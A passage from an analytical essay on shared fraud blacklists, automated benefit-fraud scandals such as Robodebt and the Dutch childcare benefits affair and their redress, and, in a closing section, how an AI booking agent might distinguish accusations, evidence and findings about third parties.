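Someone who loses an Instagram account can usually open an account with another company, but a shared blacklist can take that option away. Owen's bank accepted his receipt and unfroze his account on the ninth day, but the marker it filed is still in the blacklist, where every other member can find it. The second bank turned him down because of the marker and doesn't know that the first has reversed its decision.

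### How Cifas works

The UK's largest list of this kind is the National Fraud Database. Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation, runs it for its members, which now number more than 775 and range from banks to Amazon. Companies House, the UK's company register, joined in September 2026. Cifas says members searched its databases over 49 million times in 2023.

Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, members must contribute their own cases in return for seeing everyone else's. Each case has to meet four conditions:

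1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of the database's case types.
4. The member has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it has to provide the product anyway or the person has already had the full benefit of it.

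If Owen's blacklist were Cifas, his bank would have filed too soon. A score of 0.83 is hardly rigorous evidence about one payment for one van, and the bank had only frozen his account, which probably doesn't count as withdrawing it. The fourth condition helps prevent hasty filings, because a member normally has to be sure enough to give up a customer before it warns others about them. The evidence condition used to be stricter. An older version, quoted in a law firm's guide published by the legal directory Chambers, required the member to be able to report the person to the police with confidence.

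Cifas's *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most ever. The total includes victims as well as people accused of fraud. In identity fraud and account takeovers, which made up 72% of the cases, the real person behind the name is usually the victim, and Cifas lists these victims separately for their own protection. The accused include people suspected of being money mules, who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts. Members filed 37,261 such cases in 2023, and nearly a quarter of the people in them were aged 21 to 25. A marker can last six years, so a student who gets one at 21 may still have it at 27.

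Cifas says in *Information for Consumers* that when a search finds a marker, the member "must not simply reject an application" and has to investigate further. The purpose of that investigation is to confirm that the personal details on the application are correct. In Owen's case, it would confirm that he is Owen Tranter and that the marker is about him, but the second bank wouldn't learn anything about the van.

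Cifas also words the notices its members show customers, which warn that a record may lead others to refuse them services, finance or a job. Cifas (2018) published a guest post in which a software vendor welcomed members' new freedom to decline people automatically. *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies*, by LexisNexis, describes how the lender Advantage Finance uses LexisNexis software to automate both refusals based on matches and the filing of new cases. LexisNexis was advertising a product, so its account may leave out some of the checks. Still, a person could be refused and marked this way without anyone at the lender having looked at the case.

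Cifas has a serious argument for sharing fraud markers. Its *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* says that fraudsters move from one sector to another, so a firm that sees only its own records will miss them. Victims of identity theft also benefit when the next lender spots the thief. By Cifas' count, members prevented £2.4 billion in losses in 2025, though that figure may include loans refused to innocent people, which look the same to the lender as prevented frauds. The assessment is weaker on the harm to people who are flagged. It accepts that a marker can have a significant impact on someone, then concludes that the database's benefits outweigh people's "limited competing interests".

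### Finding the marker and disputing it

Most people seem to discover a marker only when it causes them problems. The lender Think Money wrongly marked one man in 2022, and he complained in August 2025. HSBC filed markers against a woman in March 2023 and March 2024, and she learned of them in May 2025, after she had trouble opening accounts elsewhere.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094969*, an ombudsman held that Halifax hadn't needed to tell a mortgage customer about his marker or explain it, because he had agreed at the outset that the bank could share his data. In *DRN-5623832*, another of the Service's cases, a Halifax customer objected that she couldn't offer evidence because she didn't know why the bank had marked her. The investigator suggested she ask Cifas for the details.

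According to Cifas' *Complaints Form*, a person must first ask Cifas for their data, which is free, then complain to the firm that filed the marker and normally give it eight weeks to respond. Cifas will review the case only after these steps. People can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service once the firm has rejected the complaint or the eight weeks are up. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* page, however, it handles complaints about the financial firm, not the fraud agency.

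If the data takes a month to arrive and the firm uses its eight weeks, about three months pass before the ombudsman opens the file. In *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, the Financial Ombudsman Service reports that it now resolves almost half of all cases within three months. So a person with a wrongful marker could easily spend half a year contesting it, with the marker visible throughout.

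### What counts as enough evidence

Two cases about HSBC began with nearly the same mistake. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5904193*, Mr H wrote on an application that he had moved into his home in July 2020 instead of July 2023. The form therefore did not require his earlier addresses, and a few days later HSBC recorded a fraud marker against him. He said the date was a slip and that his mental health affects how he manages such tasks. The ombudsman believed him, partly because he had given HSBC those addresses in at least three other applications that year and could hardly have expected to hide them.

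The same ombudsman decided *DRN-5681712*, a Financial Ombudsman Service case about a Mr J, who had given 2020 instead of 2021 as the year he moved into his home. The ombudsman thought this alone might have been an error. But the year before, Mr J had told HSBC that he moved in on 1 July 2019. The two different wrong dates, together with court judgments against him at the address he left out, persuaded the ombudsman that he was lying, and the marker stayed.

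The different outcomes seem fair, but the evidence that distinguished the two men was already in HSBC's records. If the bank had compared each form with the earlier ones before filing, it might never have marked Mr H. HSBC had to remove his marker but paid him nothing, because the ombudsman didn't want to reward him for an error he admitted.

Firms can more easily keep a marker in place when they have a document that looks false. Halifax found that a mortgage customer's tax papers appeared altered, and he refused to send fresh copies to the bank or the ombudsman. He argued that Halifax should have asked him for them before filing the marker. That was a fair objection, but most honest taxpayers can get these papers, so it was reasonable to count their absence against him. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276539*, Barclays had received a mortgage application with a bank statement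 that wasn't genuine. Mr S said he had never applied, but Barclays had his driving licence, a selfie taken at the time and digital identity checks that pointed to him. The ombudsman let the marker stand.

The decision on Mr S shows that the ombudsman can't help some people who did nothing wrong. If the ombudsman had believed that Mr S never applied to Barclays, Mr S wouldn't have counted as one of the bank's potential customers, and the service would have had to turn his complaint away. He could still have gone to Cifas, the data protection regulator or a court.

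Ombudsmen also describe the standard of proof in different ways. Cifas asks for reasonable grounds to *believe* that fraud occurred. In the Barclays case, the ombudsman asked whether the bank had reasonable grounds to *suspect* fraud, while the HSBC decisions require clear evidence that the customer was involved in an identified fraud. Suspicion is much easier to establish than belief. The stricter reading is better because a marker can keep someone out of banking for six years.

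People who get a wrongful marker removed don't receive much compensation. In the case covered by the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, Think Money admitted its mistake, deleted the marker and offered the man £100, then £150. The ombudsman raised the total to £250, although he hadn't shown any financial loss. If a firm pays £250 each time but only one in 20 wrongly marked customers gets that far, a wrongful marker costs the firm an average of £12.50 in compensation, plus whatever it spends on handling complaints. That gives the firm little incentive to spend an hour checking before it files a marker.

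### How many complaints succeed

Public data on complaints about Cifas markers is poor. Cifas' *Consumer Affairs* page for 2016 lists 109 complaints against fraud cases, of which it upheld 13%, or about 14. Asher, a lawyer whose firm sells help with removing markers, writes that Cifas has admitted upholding just 16.8%, but gives no year or source. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, refused a request for statistics on complaints about Cifas markers (*IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025).

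The ombudsman service upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26 and 34% the year before, but these figures cover every financial product, not just complaints about fraud markers. A separate rate for fraud markers can't be worked out from the individual decisions either, because a case normally reaches an ombudsman only if one side rejects the investigator's view.

Even a current uphold rate for Cifas would be hard to interpret, because its reviewers see a complaint only after the firm has refused it, and Cifas says most disputes go no further than the firm. Nobody publishes how many markers firms remove at that stage. As with platform appeals, finding out how many markers are wrong would require investigating a random sample, including markers that nobody has disputed.

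### One accusation counted twice

A bank will naturally worry more about someone with two markers than someone with one, but whether the extra worry is justified depends on where the second marker came from.

Suppose again that 0.1% of customers are offenders, and that a marker is 950 times as likely for an offender as for an innocent customer. (A system that catches 95% of offenders and flags 0.1% of everyone else has this ratio.) Before any marker, the odds that a customer is an offender are 1 to 999. One marker multiplies those odds by 950:

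(1 / 999) × 950 ≈ 0.95, a probability of about 49%

This is the precision from the earlier example. If a second bank runs its own test, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the first bank's, its marker multiplies the odds by 950 again:

0.95 × 950 ≈ 903, a probability of about 99.9%

But suppose the second bank filed its marker only because it had seen the first. It would have been just as likely to do so for an innocent customer as for an offender, so its marker multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 49%. A third bank that treats the two markers as independent will wrongly be almost certain that the customer is an offender.

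In the earlier example, the service flagged 19,490 people. If a second organisation copied every flag, 9,990 of those people would be innocent, whereas the third bank's reasoning implies about 22.

Real cases will often fall between a copy and an independent test. Two banks may each examine Owen's payments themselves and both be misled by the same pattern. The second marker's value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is for offenders than for innocent people *among those who already have the first*. If the second bank would mark 95% of such offenders and 30% of such innocent people, the ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2. The probability of guilt then rises to about 75%, which is still far below 99.9%.

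A Mr G applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024. His name and several other details matched ones used in fraudulent applications to other firms. Santander refused him and filed its own marker for using a false identity. It said the match obliged it to do so, but in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, the ombudsman objected that the bank had relied solely on other firms' information and hadn't investigated whether this application was fraudulent. By then Santander seemed to accept that the application was genuine. It had to remove the marker and pay Mr G £200, partly because the marker had caused trouble with his remortgage.

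The decision bound only Santander. The information from other firms that triggered the match may well still be on record, and the next lender could make the same mistake.

Another bank's report can be good evidence if the firm adds some of its own. In *DRN-6031420*, a Financial Ombudsman Service case about Monzo, the ombudsman relied on a credible report from another bank, the customer's spending, and his evasive answers to Monzo's questions. An innocent customer could have answered differently, so the answers added evidence that the report couldn't provide.

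A single firm can also double-count. HSBC put two markers on the woman who had trouble opening accounts because she had twice left out her university address, a year apart. Anyone who saw both markers might have taken her for a repeat fraudster. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5984856* accepted that students often think of such an address as temporary. She had also given HSBC another address with a default on it, which she would have been unlikely to do if she wanted to hide her debts. HSBC had to remove both markers and pay her £200.

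### Watchlists in shops

Facewatch, a British company, runs a facial-recognition system that shops share. Cameras compare each customer's face with those of people shops have reported, and staff get an alert if one matches.

Sharing the list makes false matches more common even if the software stays the same, because the software compares every customer with every face on the list, and a shared list has more faces. Suppose the software makes one false match per million comparisons. A shop with 2,000 customers a day and its own list of 100 faces would get a false match about once every five days. If the shop joined a shared list of 10,000 faces, it would get about 20 a day.

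Some errors would happen however good the software was. The BBC reported in 2025 that staff had made Danielle Horan leave two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area. The system had recognised her correctly, but she was on the watchlist because a shop had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which she had paid for. Her bank statement could have settled this quickly, but she didn't know what she was accused of when staff sent her away from either shop.

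In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after a Facewatch alert about somebody else. Sainsbury's said the software had worked and its staff had approached the wrong man. Rajah wasn't on Facewatch's list, but to establish this he had to send the company a photograph and a copy of his passport, which is more personal data than many people on the list have to provide.

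These are three different faults: a wrong match, a false entry and a mistake by staff. An accuracy figure for the software covers only wrong matches. The US Federal Trade Commission found various failures of this kind at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and in 2023 it banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a list and when it acts on a match, and answer their complaints in writing.

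### Signals between platforms

Online platforms share information too. Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets them exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as usernames, email addresses and links. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four large technology companies founded in 2017, has a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known terrorist image or video without storing a copy.

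| | Cifas | Facewatch | Lantern | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry identifies | A person | A face | Often an account | A file |
| Who adds it | A member firm | A shop | A member platform | A member platform |
| What a match should lead to | Further checks | A decision by shop staff | The platform's own investigation | A decision under the platform's own rules |
| Where to dispute it | The firm, then Cifas or an ombudsman | The shop or Facewatch | The platform that acted | The platform that acted |

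The Tech Coalition rightly treats a Lantern signal as a clue rather than proof. During Lantern's pilot, links from the file-sharing service Mega led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. If most of those belonged to abusers, this was a great success. But someone whose stolen email address became a signal would see only that Meta had banned them, and could appeal only to Meta. Even if they won, they might lose an account elsewhere the next month and never learn that both bans had the same source.

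A GIFCT hash carries less risk for the individual because it identifies a file rather than a person. But the same file can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, so a platform that deletes every match will remove some journalism. The uploader can't get the hash corrected by asking for their personal data, because the database holds nothing under their name.

### Should platforms share data on violent accounts?

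The Oversight Board wants platforms to build a similar programme for accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, and cites GIFCT and Lantern as precedents. Members would share details of the threat, its source and its target, and any relevant events outside the platform. Journalists and other people at high risk would get a dedicated reporting channel.

The case that prompted the idea of a shared programme is a good argument for it. After Meta banned the man who had threatened a journalist, he kept posting elsewhere, though to a much smaller audience. Without a shared programme, the journalist has to persuade each company separately to ban him.

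The Oversight Board's outline of the programme doesn't include any way for the account holder to dispute a shared report, or any duty to pass on a correction. The board asks for fair appeals in the same document, but an appeal to one platform doesn't clear a report that five others have received. Threats are also harder to classify than known abuse images. The board itself has ruled that some violent political language is rhetorical and should stay up, and it wants the programme to help platforms distinguish such language from real threats.

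Platforms should share the flagged post along with the label. A company that receives a picture of a bullseye over a named woman's face can judge how serious the threat is. If it receives only a username labelled "credible threat", it has to trust the other platform's judgment, and it may then add its own label, which looks like confirmation. When the post is attached, a rapid review by each platform seems well worth the risk, but an automatic ban everywhere would not be, because a hacker may have taken over the account and written the post.

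### What would make a shared blacklist fairer

Every marker should record its source. A firm that files one would have to state whether it has its own evidence or is relying on another entry, and the database would link any marker that relies on another to the original. A bank could then see that Owen has one accusation against him, not two. If the first firm withdrew its marker, the database would suspend the linked one until the second firm provided evidence of its own.

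Markers should also expire sooner when the evidence is weaker or the conduct less serious. Cifas already does this for some records. It keeps the scam reports it passes on to Meta and others for 12 months, and normally keeps people in its confidential intelligence reports on file for no more than 18 months. Members may not refuse anyone because of an intelligence report. For accusations in the main database, the limit is six years from the date of the report, whether the accusation is of money laundering or of giving a wrong date. A shorter period for a single disputed address would make little difference to lenders, because they check addresses against credit files anyway.

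Firms should tell people when they file a marker against them, except during a live investigation. Telling them would rarely tip anyone off, because by then the firm has normally refused the application or closed the account. Being told at the time would have saved the Think Money customer up to three years.

People also need one place to dispute a marker. At present, someone with markers from three firms has to complain to all three before Cifas will review them. Cifas isn't the only such database. The guide published by Chambers also lists National Hunter and National SIRA, and Cifas acknowledges that most of its members use at least one other agency. The operator of a database is better placed to take the complaint, send it to every firm involved and label the entry as disputed in the meantime. US consumer reporting agencies already have to investigate disputes themselves. Letting people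 complain to the operator would bring in more hopeless complaints from real fraudsters, but their markers would stay visible while the firms replied. It would also give someone like Mr S a hearing even if he had never been a customer.

The hardest part is getting a correction to everyone who relied on the marker. European and UK data protection law requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients were. In the United States, someone who gets an item deleted from a consumer report can have the agency notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or two years for employers. The agency can't put the item back unless the firm that supplied it certifies that it is accurate, and must tell the person within five business days of doing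 so. Similar limits on restoring deleted entries would be a sensible protection against fraud markers that reappear because another organisation kept a copy.

The operator of a shared database should find it easy to tell members when a firm withdraws a marker, because it can log which members searched for whom. Cifas also sells a monitoring service that alerts a member in real time when somebody files information connected to one of that member's existing customers. The same service could also send alerts about withdrawn markers.

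Deleting a marker does not undo the decisions that members based on it. The second bank may learn that Owen's marker has gone and do nothing, since nobody has asked it to reconsider. A better rule would require any member that refused or closed an account because of a marker to reopen the case when the marker is removed. Members may also have used the marker to train a model, which the vendor's 2018 post recommended with some caution. Rite Aid had to delete both its customers' images and the algorithms it had built from them. Deleting a model over one wrong marker among hundreds of thousands would be excessive, but a firm that learns of many wrong markers should retrain the model without them, or the model will keep flagging people who resemble Owen.

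## Repairing the harm after false accusations of benefit fraud

Owen's bank made a mistake about one customer. A public agency that builds a faulty rule into a computer system can make the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom live on the payments it then stops or claws back. Redress for them has six parts:

1. Reversal: the agency withdraws the accusation.
2. Repayment: it returns the money it took or withheld.
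3. Corrected records: it removes the accusation from its own files and tells everyone who received it.
4. Compensation: it pays for further harm, such as an eviction or an illness.
5. Apology: it admits to the person that it was wrong.
6. A search for like cases: it finds everyone else affected by the same error.

Without the search, the other five reach only the people who complained.

### Robodebt in Australia

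Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used income averaging to accuse benefit recipients of under-reporting their income. Its computers took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The calculation followed a fixed rule and was simple enough to do on paper.

Suppose a student earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If each dollar above A$100 cut her benefit by 50 cents (an invented rate), the government would demand A$5,850 from her even though she had reported everything correctly. Students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an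 article in Austaxpolicy by an expert who advised a later public inquiry.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Some of them appealed and won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes how tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against averaging in 2017 and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. An appeal would have gone to a higher tier and become public, so the department kept the flaw out of view by accepting each loss.

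Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. But the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry, later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method as early as 2014.

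The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid another A$112 million. The 2026 settlement adds A$475 million in compensation. The first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning classifier to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why they had scored highly. The authority also kept a blacklist, called FSV, that recorded signs of possible fraud by about 270,000 people. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for both its use of nationality and the blacklist.

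The model only chose whom to check, and officials did much of the harm afterwards. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry, lists what assessors now look for when deciding whether officials were biased against a parent. Officials might have stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, investigated with zero tolerance, failed to ask for a missing document, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

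Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs could lose a whole year's benefit. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court held that the law required this, so an appeal could fail even if the judge understood the facts. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors to compensate one group of parents, but they didn't. (She now runs the redress operation as a junior minister.) Journalists, a parents' lawyer and a few members of parliament eventually exposed the practice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

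About 69,500 parents applied for redress, according to a progress report by the Ministerie van Financiën. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to the Dutch parliament, counts 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. It isn't clear how many of them the model had selected. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including €1.7 billion in basic compensation.

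### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the agency sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Australia did over a year. The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated a failure to reply as fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state automatically added large penalties and later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

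The agency first estimated that these automated findings had affected more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). It finished reviewing them in 2017 and concluded that about 85%, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings involving staff and judged 44% wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement wasn't enough to make the findings reliable.

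Appeals failed to stop this because many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes seizures of pay and tax refunds without due process. Lawsuits and local reporting exposed the pattern in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year. Besides earlier refunds, it has paid a $20 million settlement to about 3,200 people.

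### Child benefit and travel data in the United Kingdom

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using airline data to look for parents who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong. A fixed rule picked out people whose travel records showed them abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC says staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend payments.

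HMRC knew the travel data had gaps. In a pilot, it had first checked tax records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. It dropped that check for the main exercise because the temporary staff it had to use weren't experienced enough to do it. Between August and October, it suspended payments to 23,794 people.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, has since reported that about 14,400 of them were eligible and 9,300 were not. The test did worst in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 people flagged were eligible. Many had flown out and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the data showed them leaving but never returning.

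The 9,300 may include people who never moved abroad. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC deemed 5,600 people to have moved abroad because they hadn't answered its letters or calls. The number of people HMRC had judged ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, so more than half of them may have been ruled out for not replying. But HMRC had also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and some of those it cleared may not have been eligible.

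Parents could formally appeal only after HMRC ended their claim, not when it suspended their payments. HMRC's complaint figures covered all child benefit claims, so they showed no increase. Phone calls were a better warning, rising from 132 a week in mid-September to 3,205 at the end of October. By then, The Detail, in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, and the Guardian had begun to publish families' stories.

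HMRC then reviewed every open case, which the other three agencies had put off for years. It used a simpler version of the employment check, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 people's payments without asking them for anything. It apologised and backdated the payments of everyone it found eligible. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### The same failures in four countries

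All four agencies reversed the burden of proof. Australia recorded a debt if a person couldn't explain the gap in their income, and HMRC stopped payments until parents proved that they lived in Britain. The most extreme form of this reversal is treating silence as an admission. Offenders may well ignore letters, but so do people who have moved house, are ill or can't face more official mail.

The notices were also hard to answer. Michigan put questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips several years old. HMRC sent most parents who had travelled to Europe a form with 73 questions. It also asked for tickets showing the return journey, which people who had never travelled didn't have. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a mother recorded as taking a flight while she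 was in hospital with sepsis.

Agencies also took or withheld money before anyone had properly heard the case. In Australia, the government deducted debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Losing money this way makes an appeal more urgent and harder, since a parent who has just lost part of her income has to pay for copies of bank statements and spend hours on the phone.

Even when people managed all this and won, the programmes continued. In Australia, an appeal tribunal ruled in favour of people who appealed, but the department kept running its programme as before.

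### Why one proven error should reopen every similar case

The argument against relying on individual appeals can be set out in steps:

1. A fault in a rule or formula affects every decision that relied on it.
2. Only some of the people affected appeal, and whether they do depends on their health, confidence and paperwork as well as the strength of their case.
3. A successful appeal changes one decision, unless someone has a duty to apply its reasoning to the others.
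4. The agency can avoid a ruling that would bind it, by accepting a defeat quietly or giving up a case before the hearing.
5. So appeals leave most of the faulty decisions in place while the agency makes new ones.
6. Proof that the rule is faulty counts against every decision that relied on it, and the agency can find those decisions in its records.
7. So once one case has proved the fault, the agency should reopen all the others without waiting for people to apply.

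Suppose an agency has made 100,000 decisions with a faulty formula and makes 2,000 more each month. If 5% of the people appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 4,000 decisions. The agency makes another 4,000 faulty decisions in two months.

A single challenge can uncover a systemic error, as Lawfare points out, but someone else has to make the agency act on it. The Australian department already knew about the error and chose to ignore it. In 2019, after one woman went to the Federal Court, it also reduced her debt to zero, which avoided a ruling on the method.

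Agencies that lose on a point that affects other people could be required either to appeal publicly within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to everyone. The royal commission made several recommendations to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions, and the Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

A stronger objection is that the cases may not be alike. Some people accused under Robodebt did owe money. When the government recalculated their debts properly, some owed as much as it had taken from them, or more. This is a good reason not to cancel every accusation automatically, but not a reason to let the decisions stand. Reopening a case means deciding it again without the faulty step, and pausing collection until the new decision is made. Some people will get the same result, but there will be a valid reason for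 it.

Cost is an obstacle if every case needs a long interview, as in the Netherlands. An agency can reduce that cost by first checking the records it already holds, which let HMRC clear more than a fifth of its cases, and keeping its caseworkers for the rest. Delay can also be expensive. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

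Officials may also say that decisions have to become final at some point. Finality matters most to claimants, who need to know that the state won't reclaim money they have already spent. The argument is much less persuasive when an agency uses it to keep money it took by mistake. A government can reopen decisions in claimants' favour without reclaiming money from them. When the Australian court set aside the 2021 settlement because new evidence had emerged, the government agreed not to recover anything it had already paid.

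Old cases are hard to prove because letters and payslips get lost. If the agency must show that it treated each person properly, it will pay some people it did treat properly. The Dutch scheme may have paid many such people.

### What the compensation schemes ask of people

| Scheme | Who can get money | Amount | Last payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2026 settlement | People who registered by May 2026 | A$1,000 or A$1,750, more with proof | July 2028 (expected) |
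| Netherlands | Parents who applied by the end of 2023 | At least €30,000, more for further damage | End of 2027 (target) |
| Michigan | People who registered in 2023, if the state first took their money on or after 9 March 2015 | About $6,250 on average, before any legal fees | 2024 |
| HMRC | Parents who showed loss or distress | About £63 on average | Few more expected |

Every scheme in the table requires people to come forward, so each one excludes many of those who didn't appeal. About 125,000 people registered for the new Robodebt settlement. Even if all of them were among the 433,000 wrongly pursued, 71% would get nothing from it. The government knows whom it took money from, and people who repaid a debt based entirely on averaging don't have to prove further loss to receive A$1,750. They could have been paid without registering, as group members were in 2022. But A$1,750 for each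 of the 381,000 people who paid something would total about A$667 million, well above the A$475 million available. Any of the A$475 million left over goes back to the government.

In Michigan the deadlines were harsher. The court applied a time limit for suing the state, so people could claim from the settlement only if the state first seized their pay on or after 9 March 2015. Fewer than a tenth of the people wrongly accused qualified. They had about nine weeks from the notice of 1 February 2023 to register, according to dates given by the State of Michigan (2023) and in the Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that they would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them.

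Larger payments usually require proof, and the people who suffered most may find it hardest to provide. One objector to the Robodebt settlement pointed out that victims often couldn't afford medical help at the time, so they have no records of the harm. Justice Beach approved the settlement anyway, partly because the fund is limited and the fixed payments require little evidence. Relatives of people who died can also claim, but they must show that the debt materially contributed to the death and that they themselves developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

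The Dutch scheme is far more generous, but it has become so slow that its delays now need redress too. Its quick first test turned away 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. By the end of 2025, courts had set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

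Parents with further losses, such as a home or a business, must file a separate claim. The old procedure would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government now offers standard sums for common kinds of damage. Parents who want more can ask for an individual calculation, but they must show that the benefits affair caused the loss. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. It had around 7,250 claims waiting in July, and at its current pace those alone would take two years, longer than the government's deadline allows.

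Generous compensation schemes can also pay people who were never wronged. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and seven people close to the process. If NRC's figure of about 20,000 is right, nearly half the recognised victims weren't victims, and the state paid them at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that officials ignored internal warnings, and that real victims waited longer as a result.

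Palmen calls the account incorrect and incomplete. She says the old mailing records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refuses to reassess the parents, because the government promised they could keep the money. She is right to keep that promise, but it means nobody will find out how many payments were mistaken.

With a minimum payment of €30,000, a parent who just meets the definition gets a life-changing sum, while one who just misses it gets nothing and has strong reason to object. A smaller automatic payment to everyone in the agency's records, with the option to claim more, would reduce both the queue and the consequences of mistakes. This would suit HMRC's case particularly well, because paying £50 to each of the 14,400 eligible parents would cost £720,000, a little over 1% of the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise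 saved.

Money also can't repair some of the harm to families. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the Dutch government promised to re-examine every case in which authorities took children from affected parents, but isn't doing so for now. However, children may have a stronger claim to damages of their own. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), reports that a court in The Hague ruled on 25 November 2026 that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

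## How AI agents should treat accusations from third parties

The agencies that wrongly accused benefit claimants at least kept files that courts and journalists eventually saw. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that can send messages and fill in forms by itself, can act on an accusation within seconds and leave only a log that nobody reads. Suppose a concert hall uses an agent to book its piano tuners, and the agent receives this email: "Don't hire Owen Tranter. He sold a van that wasn't his." This is a third-party accusation because Owen is neither the agent's user nor its operator. He doesn't know the email exists, and the hall has no form for replying to it.

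### Accusation, evidence and finding

An accusation is a claim that someone has done wrong. Evidence is anything more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, or the other way round. A finding is a conclusion reached by someone with authority to decide, who has examined the evidence and given the accused a chance to answer. The email claiming that Owen sold a stolen van is an accusation. It also counts as weak evidence, because people accuse the guilty more often than the innocent. Purchase papers for the van in another man's name would be stronger evidence, and a court judgment that Owen sold a stolen van would be a finding.

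All of these reach a language model as text, so they are easy to mix up. The marker that Owen's bank filed looks like a finding, but the bank filed it without hearing from him. If the hall's agent writes "Owen Tranter: sold stolen van" in the supplier records without noting who said so, the next agent to open the record will read the accusation as a fact.

The agent can play three roles. It receives an accusation when it reads the email and has to decide whether to keep booking Owen. It passes the accusation on if it tells the hall's manager or another venue. It makes an accusation if it writes to the police in its own words that Owen sold a stolen van.

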